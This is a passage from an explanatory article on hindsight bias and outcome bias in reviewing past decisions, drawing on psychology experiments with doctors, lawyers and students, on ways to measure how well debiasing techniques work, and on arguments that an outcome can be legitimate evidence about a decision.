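# Reducing the effect of outcome knowledge in incident and peer review

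## Hindsight bias, outcome bias and how a reduction is measured

Hospitals, airlines, courts and regulators review past decisions, and the reviewers nearly always know how things turned out. Outcome knowledge is what a reviewer knows about a decision's result that the decision-maker could not have known at the time. Psychologists have studied its effect on judgement since the 1970s and distinguish two errors. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely, or more foreseeable, because one knows it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision's quality by its result, even after allowing for what the decision-maker knew. The decision under review may be a surgeon's or a manager's, and it may be AI-assisted, meaning that a person made it after seeing an AI system's output.

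Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students the case of a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The two versions of the case were identical except that the operation succeeded in one and the man died in the other.

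Suppose the file omits the 8% risk of death, and a reviewer has to estimate how risky the operation looked beforehand. A reviewer who does not know the outcome estimates 10%, while one who has read that the man died estimates 20%. The extra 10 points are hindsight bias, an error in judging probability. Now suppose the file includes the 8%. A reviewer who accepts that figure but still rates the physician's decision lower because the man died shows outcome bias, an error in judging the quality of the decision. In a real review both can occur together, since a death that seems to have been likely makes the decision to operate look reckless. But a technique could correct the reviewer's estimate of the risk without changing the verdict on the physician, so each error needs its own measurement.

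### Fischhoff's experiments on probability

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) describes the design that most later work has followed. Students in Israel read 150-word accounts of events they probably didn't know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. A Before group read the account with no ending. Four After groups read the same account plus a sentence that reported one of the outcomes as true, so three of the four groups received a false ending. Everyone then divided 100% among the four outcomes. The Before group's answers are foresight judgements, made without outcome knowledge, and serve as the baseline.

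| Outcome of the war | Before group | After group that read this ending | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 |

Fischhoff ran six such experiments on four events. Reporting an outcome raised its judged probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 points on average. It also changed which facts readers considered relevant. One sentence said that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Readers who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Knowing how an incident ended may likewise change which facts a reviewer picks out of the file as important.

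He then tested whether people could undo the effect on request. Another 80 students read accounts with endings and were asked to answer as if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than the Before group's. A further 94 had to guess the answers of other students who had not known the ending, and their gap was 8.7 points. Neither gap was significantly smaller than 10.8 points, so chance could easily account for the reduction. Guessing other students' answers is the task closest to peer review, where the reviewer has to reconstruct a colleague's view of the case.

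All of these comparisons use a between-subjects design, in which different people see different outcomes. In a within-subjects design, the same people see all the outcomes. Hindsight bias researchers also ask people for an estimate before an event and then ask them to recall that estimate afterwards. Fischhoff reports one such study about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, in which people later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred.

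Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a hindsight bias of Cohen's d = 0.60, meaning that the two group means were 0.60 standard deviations apart. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists that study as a success and two others as failures, one by Pinto in 2024 and one by Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*. So many studies have found the bias that two failures cast little doubt on its existence, but they are a reason not to assume its size is constant.

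### Baron and Hershey's experiments on quality

An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by giving participants all the relevant facts, including the probabilities. In the first of five experiments, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). Baron and Hershey told them to judge the thinking behind each decision. A physician's decision to do a bypass operation scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings were 0.70 of a point higher on average when the outcome was good.

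That experiment's within-subjects design probably reduced the effect. Many students said they remembered their rating of the earlier twin case and repeated it, and 46% of the pairs received equal ratings. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias, as did the ratings of the four who believed they had not taken the outcome into account.

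Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment addressed the possibility that the students took "a bad decision" to mean a decision that ended badly, or that they were blaming the physician's surgical skill. The physician who made the decision never performed the operation, and Baron and Hershey left out the ratings of anyone who thought that outcomes should count. A gap of 2.9 points remained on a scale from −30 to 30. This is small, but the effect also appeared in predictions of the physician's future competence. The gap was 9.9 points on the same scale for gambles for money, where a roulette wheel settled the result and hidden medical knowledge could not be a factor.

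The last experiment paired better reasoning with a worse outcome. Each participant imagined a fellow student who was choosing bets for both of them. In one version, the student bet first on a deck with an unknown mixture of red and black cards, and then on an ordinary deck. Winning on the unknown deck is some reason to stay with it and losing is some reason to leave, so switching after a loss was better reasoned than switching after a win. Among participants who read of wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. Among those who read of losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

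Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case in a preregistered study, meaning that they publicly filed their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Each of the 692 online participants saw only one ending. On average, they rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Dividing the difference of 1.36 by a standard deviation of about 1.25 gives a d of roughly 1.1. When the patient had made the decision, d was 0.77.

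Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, a much smaller share than the seven in eight who said so in 1988. Among those 44 the effect was still d = 0.64, with a wide 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.08. Most participants were therefore not breaking a rule they accepted, and merely reminding them of it would presumably do little. As Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge, no group rated the decision without knowing an outcome, so it is impossible to tell how far success raised the ratings and how far failure lowered them. The 1988 experiment has the same gap. The effect of failure is the more useful figure for incident review, which mostly begins from a bad outcome.

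### Where hindsight bias comes from

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) traces the bias to memory, sense-making, the ease with which people understand what happened, and motive. New information strengthens the memories that fit it and leaves the rest inactive. In one study the paper cites, people were told which way a company's share price had moved, and their thoughts about the company mostly agreed with the movement. People also make sense of an outcome by building a causal story, and the better the story, the greater the bias. This is awkward for incident investigation, because its purpose is to arrive at a causal story.

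How easily people can explain an outcome affects hindsight bias separately from the content of the explanation, because people mistake an easy explanation for a certain one. In several experiments, participants had to give either two or ten reasons for what had happened. Those who gave two, which is easier, showed more hindsight bias. The effect disappeared when the experimenters led participants to attribute their feeling of ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

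People's wish to see the world as orderly and to think well of themselves can affect hindsight bias. Someone who had control over a bad result tends to say that nobody could have seen it coming, whereas a bystander gains by claiming to have known. Peer reviewers are normally bystanders to the case, so on this account the wish to think well of themselves would increase their hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs also distinguish three forms of the bias: falsely remembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), believing that the event was inevitable, and believing that one could have foreseen it. An experiment that measures only one of these may miss a change in the others.

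Newer work on memory helps to explain why Fischhoff's students could not disregard the outcome. Gross, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the populations of countries, showed them the true values, and then asked them to recall their first estimates. The recalled estimates shifted towards the true values. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, tested the same idea with 300 participants, who estimated the sugar content of foods. *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation* (Kreis, 2025) describes the design. After making their first estimates, one group saw the true values for those foods, another saw the values for different foods, and a third saw the first group's numbers labelled as the longitudes of European cities. A control group read an unrelated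 text.

Recalled estimates moved towards the truth in both groups that had learned something about sugar, even when people had seen nothing about the particular foods they were recalling. Both groups also made better estimates for new foods. Neither change appeared in the longitude group or the control group, so exposure to numbers was not enough; people had to be able to learn from them. On this view, hindsight bias is a by-product of useful learning, and an instruction to ignore the outcome asks reviewers to judge using earlier knowledge that the outcome has already changed. However, updating cannot be the whole explanation, since Kreis notes that the recalled estimates moved less than the estimates for new foods improved. Recalling one's own guess about sugar is also quite different from judging a colleague's decision.

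### How large the bias is on average

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, covered 122 studies and found an average correlation of r = .17 between outcome knowledge and judgement, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, covered 95 studies and found a mean d of .39, with a 95% confidence interval from .36 to .42. The two results are similar, since an r of .17 converts to a d of about .35 when groups are of equal size (d = 2r / √(1 − r²)). If judgements follow a normal distribution, a d of .39 means that the average person with outcome knowledge gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people without it.

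Whether a shift of that size changes any decisions depends on the case. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that between 0% and a maximum of 7–27% of people might decide differently because of the bias, depending on how familiar the task is and what kind of outcome they learn about. A shift of a few percentage points in estimated probability may change the verdict of a reviewer who was nearly undecided, but will not change that of one who was already sure the decision was sound.

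The averages also mix different tasks. Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, which ask for a fact such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories. They also found larger effects with neutral outcomes than with good or bad ones, and with objective rather than subjective estimates of probability. A review of a harmful incident is a case history with a bad outcome, so the overall mean of .39 may overstate its hindsight bias. Reviewers with more expertise cannot be assumed to show less bias, because the 1991 analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias but the 2004 analysis, as Roese and Vohs report, found no relation. None of these figures covers outcome bias. The d of 1.1 for the bypass case concerns a rating of quality, so comparing it with .39 does not show that outcome bias is nearly three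 times as strong.

### Measuring a reduction

A debiasing technique is any instruction, question or procedure meant to bring a reviewer's judgement closer to a foresight judgement. A consider-the-alternative instruction is a request to explain how events could have turned out differently, or why another conclusion could be right. In outcome-blinded review, reviewers receive a case file with the outcome removed. In staged disclosure, they receive the case in steps and record a judgement before they learn the outcome. A structured foreseeability question is a fixed question about what a person could have expected from the information available at the time.

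To find out how much a technique achieves, one needs at least three groups. Suppose that a foresight group puts the chance of harm at 30%, a hindsight group at 50%, and a hindsight group that has used the technique at 42%. The bias was 20 points and is now 12, so the technique has removed 8 of 20 points, or 40%. In general, with F for the foresight mean, H for the hindsight mean and T for the mean with the technique:

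share of the bias removed = (H − T) / (H − F)

Without the foresight group, we would know only that estimates fell from 50% to 42%, not whether those 8 points were most of the bias or a small part of it. If T falls below F, the formula gives more than 100%, which means the technique has overcorrected. The ratio is also unreliable when the original bias is small, since a chance shift of 2 points would look like a 50% cut in a bias of 4. Fischhoff's instruction to answer as if one did not know the ending provides a real example. A fall from 10.8 to 9.2 points is a cut of about 15%, and a fall to 8.7 is a cut of about 19%. Both figures are rough, because the groups came from different classes of students and he found neither fall significant.

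The study also needs a fourth group that uses the technique without knowing the outcome. This group's answers show whether the technique simply makes people give lower numbers, whatever they have read.

| Invented example | No technique | Technique that reduces bias | Technique that lowers every estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight group | 30% | 30% | 22% |
| Hindsight group | 50% | 42% | 42% |
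| Remaining bias | 20 points | 12 points | 20 points |

The hindsight groups in the last two columns give the same answer. Anyone who compared both with the original 30% would conclude that both techniques achieved a 40% cut, even though one of them did not reduce the bias at all.

Ratings of quality need the same check. If a technique raised the rating of the failed bypass decision from 0.45 to 1.05 and that of the successful one from 1.81 to 2.41, the gap would still be 1.36, and the reviewers would only have become more lenient. Researchers who looked at the failed case alone could mistake this for fairer treatment of the physician, so they have to try the technique on cases without the harmful outcome too. They should also include some decisions that were poor given the information available at the time, because a lenient reviewer will pass those as well.

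A finding that the remaining bias was "not significant", which is common in reports on these techniques, does not show that the bias is gone. Suppose that the first example, where 12 points of bias remained, had 25 reviewers in each group and that individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 26. It includes zero, so the remaining bias is not significant, but it also includes 20, the bias before the technique was used. With 250 reviewers in each group, the interval for the same 12 points would run from about 8 to 16, and the remaining bias would be significant.

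To show that a technique reduces the bias, researchers must test the difference between the bias with it and the bias without it. Finding a significant bias without the technique and a non-significant one with it is not enough. To show that the bias has practically vanished, they need an equivalence test. They decide in advance on the smallest bias that would matter, say 5 points, and then show that the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Aiyer and colleagues ran such a test with a limit of d = 0.21, and the outcome bias in their data clearly exceeded it.

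## When an outcome is fair evidence about a decision

The formula for the share of bias removed treats the foresight judgement as correct and counts any movement away from it as error. But reviewers can be right to consider the outcome. Bad decisions lead to harm more often than good ones do, so harm is some evidence of a bad decision. A technique that stops reviewers from using this evidence could make their verdicts less accurate.

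### Who knew what

Baron and Hershey divide the information about a decision into three classes. Actor information is what only the decision-maker knew when deciding. Judge information is what only the reviewer knows when evaluating the decision. Joint information is what both know. The outcome is judge information. It does not directly affect the quality of the decision, because the decision-maker could not have known it. But it can be evidence about what the decision-maker knew and the reviewer does not.

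"Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation" discusses an experiment by Mitchell and Kalb in which nurses read about a colleague who had left a bed railing down. In one version the patient fell out of bed, and in another the patient came to no harm. Knowing about the fall affected how likely the nurses thought it had been, which looks like hindsight bias. However, the account left out details the colleague could have seen, such as whether the patient was alert or sleeping fitfully. A fall makes it more likely that the patient was restless, and leaving the railing down beside a restless patient is a worse decision. In the paper's bypass case, by contrast, both the physician and the people judging the decision knew that the risk was 8%, so the outcome gave the judges no further evidence about the risk the physician knew of.

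Sanchirico (2003) argues in *Finding Error* that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the decision-maker was in a position to know about the risk and is now unable or unwilling to tell the reviewer everything. Incident reviews will often meet both conditions. A surgeon under investigation has reasons to be selective, and even a candid one cannot write down everything they saw at the bedside.

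Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* introduces the problem with *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1988 case in which American judges disagreed about whether a jury should learn an outcome. A police officer had shot a driver who reached into his coat. The officer described a quick movement, as if for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this, and a search found no weapon. Most of the judges held that the jury should not learn that the driver was unarmed, because jurors would then know more than the officer had known. The dissenters replied that this fact could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. The dissenters have the better argument, since the movement was part of what the officer could see when he fired, and the witnesses disagreed about it. If a clear video had settled what the officer saw, the absence of a weapon would have added little.

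### How much an outcome should change the verdict

Suppose that a fifth of the decisions in a hospital department are careless, and that harm follows 30% of careless decisions and 10% of careful ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, the numbers are as follows.

| | Careless | Careful | Share careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Harm followed | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| No harm followed | 140 | 720 | 16% |

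A reviewer who knows nothing else about a case should therefore raise the probability of carelessness from 20% to about 43% after learning that harm occurred, and lower it to about 16% after learning that all went well. The result for harm can also be calculated by applying Bayes' rule to odds. The odds of carelessness start at 1 to 4, and harm is three times as likely after a careless decision as after a careful one, so the odds become 3 to 4, or a probability of 3/7. Wittlin proposes the same comparison as a test of relevance in court, where an outcome is relevant to the extent that one side's account of events makes it more likely than the other side's does.

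Even so, 80 of the 140 harmful decisions were careful, so anyone who inferred carelessness from harm alone would be wrong more often than right. Hershey and Baron wrote in 1992 that outcomes are a valid but imperfect indicator whenever the decision-maker has, or should have, more information than the judge. But Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, called their criticism of research on the subject a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing from "carelessness causes harm" and "there was harm" to "there was carelessness". That objection is fair when a reviewer treats harm as proof of carelessness, but not when the reviewer only raises the estimated probability of carelessness from 20% to 43%.

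A committee that reviews only harmful cases can easily count the harm twice. If it has found carelessness in 43% of its cases, that figure already includes the effect of the harm. Treating the harm in the next case as fresh evidence would triple the odds again and raise the estimate to 69%.

The outcome adds no evidence when the file already contains everything that bears on the quality of the decision, including what the decision-maker knew and which checks they made. If the file describes a careful decision, the odds of carelessness are zero before the reviewer learns of the harm, and tripling them still gives zero. If it describes a careless decision, a good outcome would not have made that decision careful. Sanchirico treats the outcome as a proxy for the decision-maker's information, and the proxy has no further value once the reviewer has that information from another source.

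He illustrates the point with two urns of 100 balls. One holds 75 red and 25 black, the other 25 red and 75 black, and a coin toss decides which one the experimenter uses. The experimenter draws one ball, shows it only to a first group, and puts it back. That group should be 75% confident that the urn is mostly red if the ball is red, and 25% confident if it is black. A second group knows about the draw but not its result, so they should think it equally likely that the first group saw red or black.

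Everyone then sees another red ball drawn. The second group should now be 75% confident that the urn is mostly red. The probability that the first group had earlier seen a red ball rises to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%. The public ball represents the outcome, and it is evidence about what the first group believed even though they formed that belief before seeing it.

If the second group then learns that the private ball was red, it can tell that the first group should have been 75% confident that the urn was mostly red, and the public ball provides no further information about that belief. The public ball is still evidence about the urn, because two red balls together justify 90% confidence that the urn is mostly red. Similarly, a hospital can learn from a death that an operation is more dangerous than it had thought, without concluding that the surgeon who relied on the earlier figure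 decided badly.

### Hedden's defence of hindsight bias

The philosopher Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, goes further and argues that hindsight bias is often perfectly rational. Let H be the event that happened and S the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the decision-maker's evidence supported expecting it. On one of his two definitions, a reviewer shows hindsight bias if

E(S | H) > E(S)

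In words, the reviewer's estimate of how strongly the evidence pointed to H is higher given that H happened. The definition doesn't require the estimate to be too high, so a rational reviewer could meet it.

One reason a reviewer might rationally treat an outcome as evidence about a decision is that the file is missing some of the evidence. Hedden gives the example of a juror who must judge how probable a derailment was on a dangerous stretch of track. Experimenters give mock jurors a good deal of background material, but a long-serving railway employee will have seen many things that a short briefing cannot convey. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so news of a derailment makes it more likely that the unseen evidence pointed to danger. This generalizes Baron and Hershey's point about actor information.

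Hedden also argues that the outcome can be informative even to a reviewer who has all the evidence, if the reviewer is unsure what it supports. He imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who cannot remember one step of the formula. One version gives exposed people a 0.999 probability of cancer and the other gives 0.001. The analyst considers both versions equally likely to be right, then learns that an exposed person has developed the cancer. By Bayes' rule, the analyst's confidence in the 0.999 version should rise from 50% to 99.9%. A peer reviewer who has the full chart but cannot tell how alarming a scan should have looked is in a similar position.

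Hedden argues that even a perfectly rational reviewer can be unsure what a body of evidence supports, and he borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A flawless reasoner proves a theorem and then hears that her coffee contained a drug that causes unnoticeable logical mistakes in 99% of people. She ought to doubt her proof even though it is correct. If Hedden is wrong about ideal reasoners, he can still claim that hindsight bias is a sensible response to ordinary human limits, which is enough for incident review. Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, add that, on standard assumptions, almost any evidence is partly evidence about what one's evidence supports.

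People's memories of their own forecasts are a harder case. Sanchirico considers it plainly irrational to use the outcome to work out what you would have thought without it. The online essay *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* argues that this is rational for people who are unsure of their own opinion and trust their own judgement. A commenter objected that later events cannot change the probability a person gave earlier. That is true, but the probability can still be unknown, like the colour of the private ball. The essay's argument no longer applies once people have written their estimate down, which is a reason to record a reviewer's judgement before revealing the outcome.

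Hedden calls his defence partial because people may shift their estimates further than the evidence warrants, or shift them to protect their self-esteem. But he warns that asking jurors to consider the opposite outcome, or hiding the outcome from them, may make their judgements worse.

### Gerken's reply and the size of the error

In *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*, Gerken (2024) restates Hedden's insights as two principles. He argues that psychologists often recognise these principles, use them in their explanations and design their studies around them, and he concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases. Baron and Hershey's work supports him, since they set out the legitimate use of outcomes before testing for the illegitimate one. Legal scholars were less careful, as Sanchirico searched the large literature applying hindsight bias to law and found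 only two references to the rational use of outcomes, both in footnotes.

Sanchirico also doubts some of Baron and Hershey's controls. Participants had the statistics for an average patient, but they may have imagined that the physician knew more about the actual patient. In the card-deck experiment, participants who did not understand the probabilities may have assumed that the student choosing the bets did. These doubts are reasonable, but he raises none about the roulette-wheel gambles. Participants rated winning bets higher there too, and neither missing evidence nor uncertainty about what the evidence supported can explain the difference. Gerken's conclusion looks right, at least for outcome bias.

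Fischhoff's results are less clear-cut. Everyone had read the same account, so readers had no reason to infer from the ending that a decision-maker knew something they didn't. But a short history of a war does not determine the probability of each ending, so a reader who trusted the reported ending had some reason to reconsider what the facts implied. Most of the endings were false, which makes the comparison even harder because a reasonable response to false information also produces an error. His design does not separate the justified part of the shift in readers' probability estimates from the rest.

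The separation affects how one scores a debiasing technique. Suppose reviewers in the department above put the probability of carelessness at 20% without the outcome and at 70% once they know of harm, when that knowledge justifies only 43%. An ideal technique would bring them down from 70% to 43%, yet its score under the formula for the share of bias removed would be only 54%. A technique that scored 100% would return them to 20% and so discard good evidence. Sanchirico adds that if people make too little use of outcomes as evidence about what others knew, an irrational shift in the direction the evidence supports may be compensating, and removing it would increase their errors.

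### Learning, discipline and compensation

How a review should use the outcome also depends on the review's purpose. A review meant for learning should take the outcome into account, because outcomes help people estimate the risks of similar decisions. How much they help depends on what people already knew. If a hospital has recorded 400 deaths in 5,000 cases of an operation, one more death leaves the death rate at about 8%. For a new operation with one death in ten cases, a death in the next case would raise the rate from 10% to 18%.

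Disciplinary reviewers judge whether someone was at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two otherwise conscientious drivers who both forgot to have their brakes checked. The brakes fail in both cars, but only one driver has a child in the way. According to the Control Principle, we can morally assess people only for what depends on factors under their control, so the two drivers are equally to blame. Some philosophers add that one person can be responsible for more things than another, including a death, without being more blameworthy.

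Baron and Hershey see a case for letting punishment depend partly on results. It is usually difficult to establish what a person knew, and the severity of the consequences is a clue to how negligent the person was. A general rule of this kind may also set clearer precedents, even where the person's knowledge is not in doubt. Legal codes differ on whether results should affect punishment. American criminal law generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, while the Model Penal Code prescribes equal punishment for attempts and completed crimes for at least some offences.

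Compensation depends on the outcome, because a negligence claim requires that someone suffered harm. A careless driver who harms no one owes no compensation. But an injury does not prove that the driver was careless, so a panel that has to decide both fault and payment should decide them separately. Otherwise sympathy for the injured person can lead the panel to find fault.

### When hiding the outcome loses information

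How much hiding the outcome weakens a review of fault depends on what is in the file. Suppose that, in the same invented department, some files contain a document that is more common after careful decisions than after careless ones. Suppose also that, among careful decisions, harm is equally common with and without the document, and that the same is true among careless decisions.

| What the file contains | Probability of carelessness before learning of harm | After learning of harm | Shift |
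|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the person decided | 20% | 43% | 23 points |
| A signed checklist, present after 90% of careful and 30% of careless decisions | 8% | 20% | 12 points |
| Detailed notes, present after 90% of careful and 3% of careless decisions | 0.8% | 2.4% | 1.6 points |
| A complete record of a careful decision | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

On average, though not in every case, a review loses more information by hiding the outcome when the record is thinner. If the checklist is missing, the probability of carelessness is 64%, and learning that harm occurred raises it to 84%, nearly as large a shift as with no record.

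The loss from hiding the outcome has to be weighed against the overreaction of reviewers who see it. With an empty file, the two errors are similar in size: hiding the harm leaves the estimate 23 points too low, while a reviewer who sees it and jumps to 70% is 27 points too high. With detailed notes, hiding the harm puts the estimate off by only 1.6 points, and a reviewer who saw it and went to even 10% would be further from the justified figure. Outcome-blinded review is therefore best suited to decisions whose reasons someone wrote down at the time.

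## Experiments on how outcomes sway professional reviewers

Baron and Hershey tested students, and Aiyer and colleagues tested online participants. Professionals know more about good practice in their own field, so they might rely less on the outcome. Researchers have tested this by giving professionals vignettes, or short written cases, that differ only in their endings. The difference in ratings between endings is roughly what a debiasing technique has to reduce. Some of that difference may be justified, since a vignette leaves out much of what the decision-maker knew.

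### Temporary and permanent injuries in anaesthesia

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, started with 21 cases, covering eight kinds of complication, in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient temporarily or permanently. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in the injury, replacing a temporary injury with a plausible permanent one, or the reverse. They randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthesiologists who did not know the study's purpose. The anaesthesiologists rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own idea of reasonable and prudent practice.

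In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was worse. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the proportion of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. These similar but opposite shifts rule out the possibility that the invented endings merely made the cases seem odd and so more open to criticism, because ratings would then have fallen whichever way the injury was changed.

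Reviewers had so few categories to choose from that a small change of mind can switch the rating of anyone close to the line between two, so a fall of 31 points in the share of favourable ratings does not mean that each reviewer became much more critical. Every version also ended in an injury, so the experiment does not show how reviewers would have rated the same care without knowing the outcome.

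### Comparisons with reviewers who saw no outcome

Gupta and colleagues (2011), in *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments*, wrote six cases with care of varying quality and had 587 emergency physicians rate the care. Some physicians saw no outcomes, while others saw a mixture of good and bad ones. In every case, ratings were highest after a good outcome and lowest after a bad one. The shift was about one step on a five-step scale, such as from "good" to "average", for care of middling quality, and smaller for care that was clearly good or clearly bad.

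Good outcomes raised the ratings more than bad outcomes lowered them, so less than half of the gap in ratings came from the bad outcomes. A technique for reviewing harmful incidents would therefore have less bias to remove than a comparison of good and bad outcomes suggests.

That conclusion does not hold for every case. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, adapted four of the same cases to Dutch guidelines and gave them to 191 doctors, mostly emergency physicians. The doctors judged whether the care was adequate and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. The ending affected both judgements in three of the cases but made no significant difference to either in the fourth, a headache case with excellent care.

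| Case, with the intended quality of care | Care adequate, bad outcome | Care adequate, no outcome given | Care adequate, good outcome | Estimated risk, bad outcome | Estimated risk, no outcome given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% | 32.4% | 14.9% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% | 43.5% | 32.1% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% | 62.2% | 49.2% |

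In the abdominal pain case, the bad outcome lowered approval of the physician's care by 40 points, while the good outcome raised it by only 4. In the chest pain case, the bad outcome lowered approval by 3 points and the good outcome raised it by 16. This is partly because approval started at 84% in the abdominal pain case, so it could not rise much, and at 8% in the chest pain case, so it could not fall much. In a review of a harmful incident, approval can fall furthest for a doctor whose care most colleagues would have approved had they not known the result.

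In the chest pain case, knowing about the bad outcome raised doctors' estimates of its probability by 13 points. It hardly changed their verdict on the care, because nearly all of them considered the care inadequate even without knowing the outcome.

### Judging company directors

Legal professionals who investigate bankruptcies also show hindsight bias and outcome bias. In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors’ liability*, Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments with a total of 1,729 lawyers, insolvency practitioners and other specialists. They excluded 260 people who read the material too quickly. The case described a new chief executive's risky plan to rescue a failing company.

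In the first experiment, half the participants also read that the company went bankrupt. They rated the plan 6.19 on average on a scale from 1 (best) to 11 (worst), compared with 4.83 among those who did not know the outcome, a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Hindsight bias was much smaller. Participants who knew of the bankruptcy judged that it had been 52.1% likely beforehand, compared with 48.5% in the other group (d = 0.20).

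In the second experiment, participants estimated the probabilities of three different endings, which is closer to Fischhoff's method. This time the estimated probability of bankruptcy rose from 34.0% to 41.9% (d = 0.49). Another group read that the company survived. On a seven-point scale, where higher again meant worse, the plan scored 4.46 after bankruptcy, 3.63 with no ending and 2.53 after survival. Success changed the ratings more than failure did, as it had among Gupta's physicians.

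The effect of failure alone, which Aiyer and colleagues could not separate from that of success, was again about d = 0.65. Some of this effect may be justified, since the case was only about 400 words long.

Strohmaier and colleagues also asked participants how strongly they believed in free will, which earlier research had linked to a wish to punish. In the first experiment, the bankruptcy worsened strong believers' ratings by 1.79 points and weaker believers' ratings by 0.95. In the second, a similar difference appeared after bankruptcy but not after a rescue. This suggests that a desire to blame someone contributes to the bias, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not measure that desire.

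### How the outcome changes the criticism

The outcome also influences the reasons reviewers are required to give. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners to assess six cases in which the trainee settled on one diagnosis without testing for another plausible one. For example, one trainee treated breathlessness with antibiotics for presumed pneumonia and never considered a blood clot in the lungs. The patient recovered in one version and deteriorated from a clot in the other.

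The supervisors gave identical reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the average score fell from a pass to a fail when the outcome was bad. Supervisors also made more negative points after a bad outcome, 2.35 per case instead of 1.80. Yet about 97% of their feedback concerned the diagnostic process, so readers would have seen little sign that the outcome had affected it. Van Sassen and colleagues had the supervisors score each case again after writing their feedback, and the scores did not change significantly, so writing down their reasons evidently did not correct the bias.

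Outcomes also sway reviewers who are looking for errors in the decision-maker's thinking. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to identify cognitive biases from a list in eight ambiguous cases. The physicians were all members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine and so unusually interested in diagnostic error. They reported an average of 1.75 biases when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one.

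These physicians read the same account of the reasoning in both versions and barely agreed on which biases it contained, so the bad outcome probably didn't help them recognise real faults. A review form that asks which biases led to an incident may mostly record the reviewer's own hindsight bias.

Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, listened to doctors discuss a case based on an English homicide investigation. Halfway through the discussion, each group learned one of three outcomes: the patient had died by suicide, had killed someone, or had neither come to harm nor harmed anyone. Groups that learned of a homicide began to emphasise parts of a letter about risk to others that they had paid less attention to before. Fischhoff's readers had also changed their minds about which facts were relevant. Groups that learned of no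 incident came to see the original plan far more favourably. The doctors' own preferred plans did not change. These preliminary results from a very small sample suggest that an outcome can change how reviewers read a file without changing what they would have done.

### Blame and punishment after safety incidents

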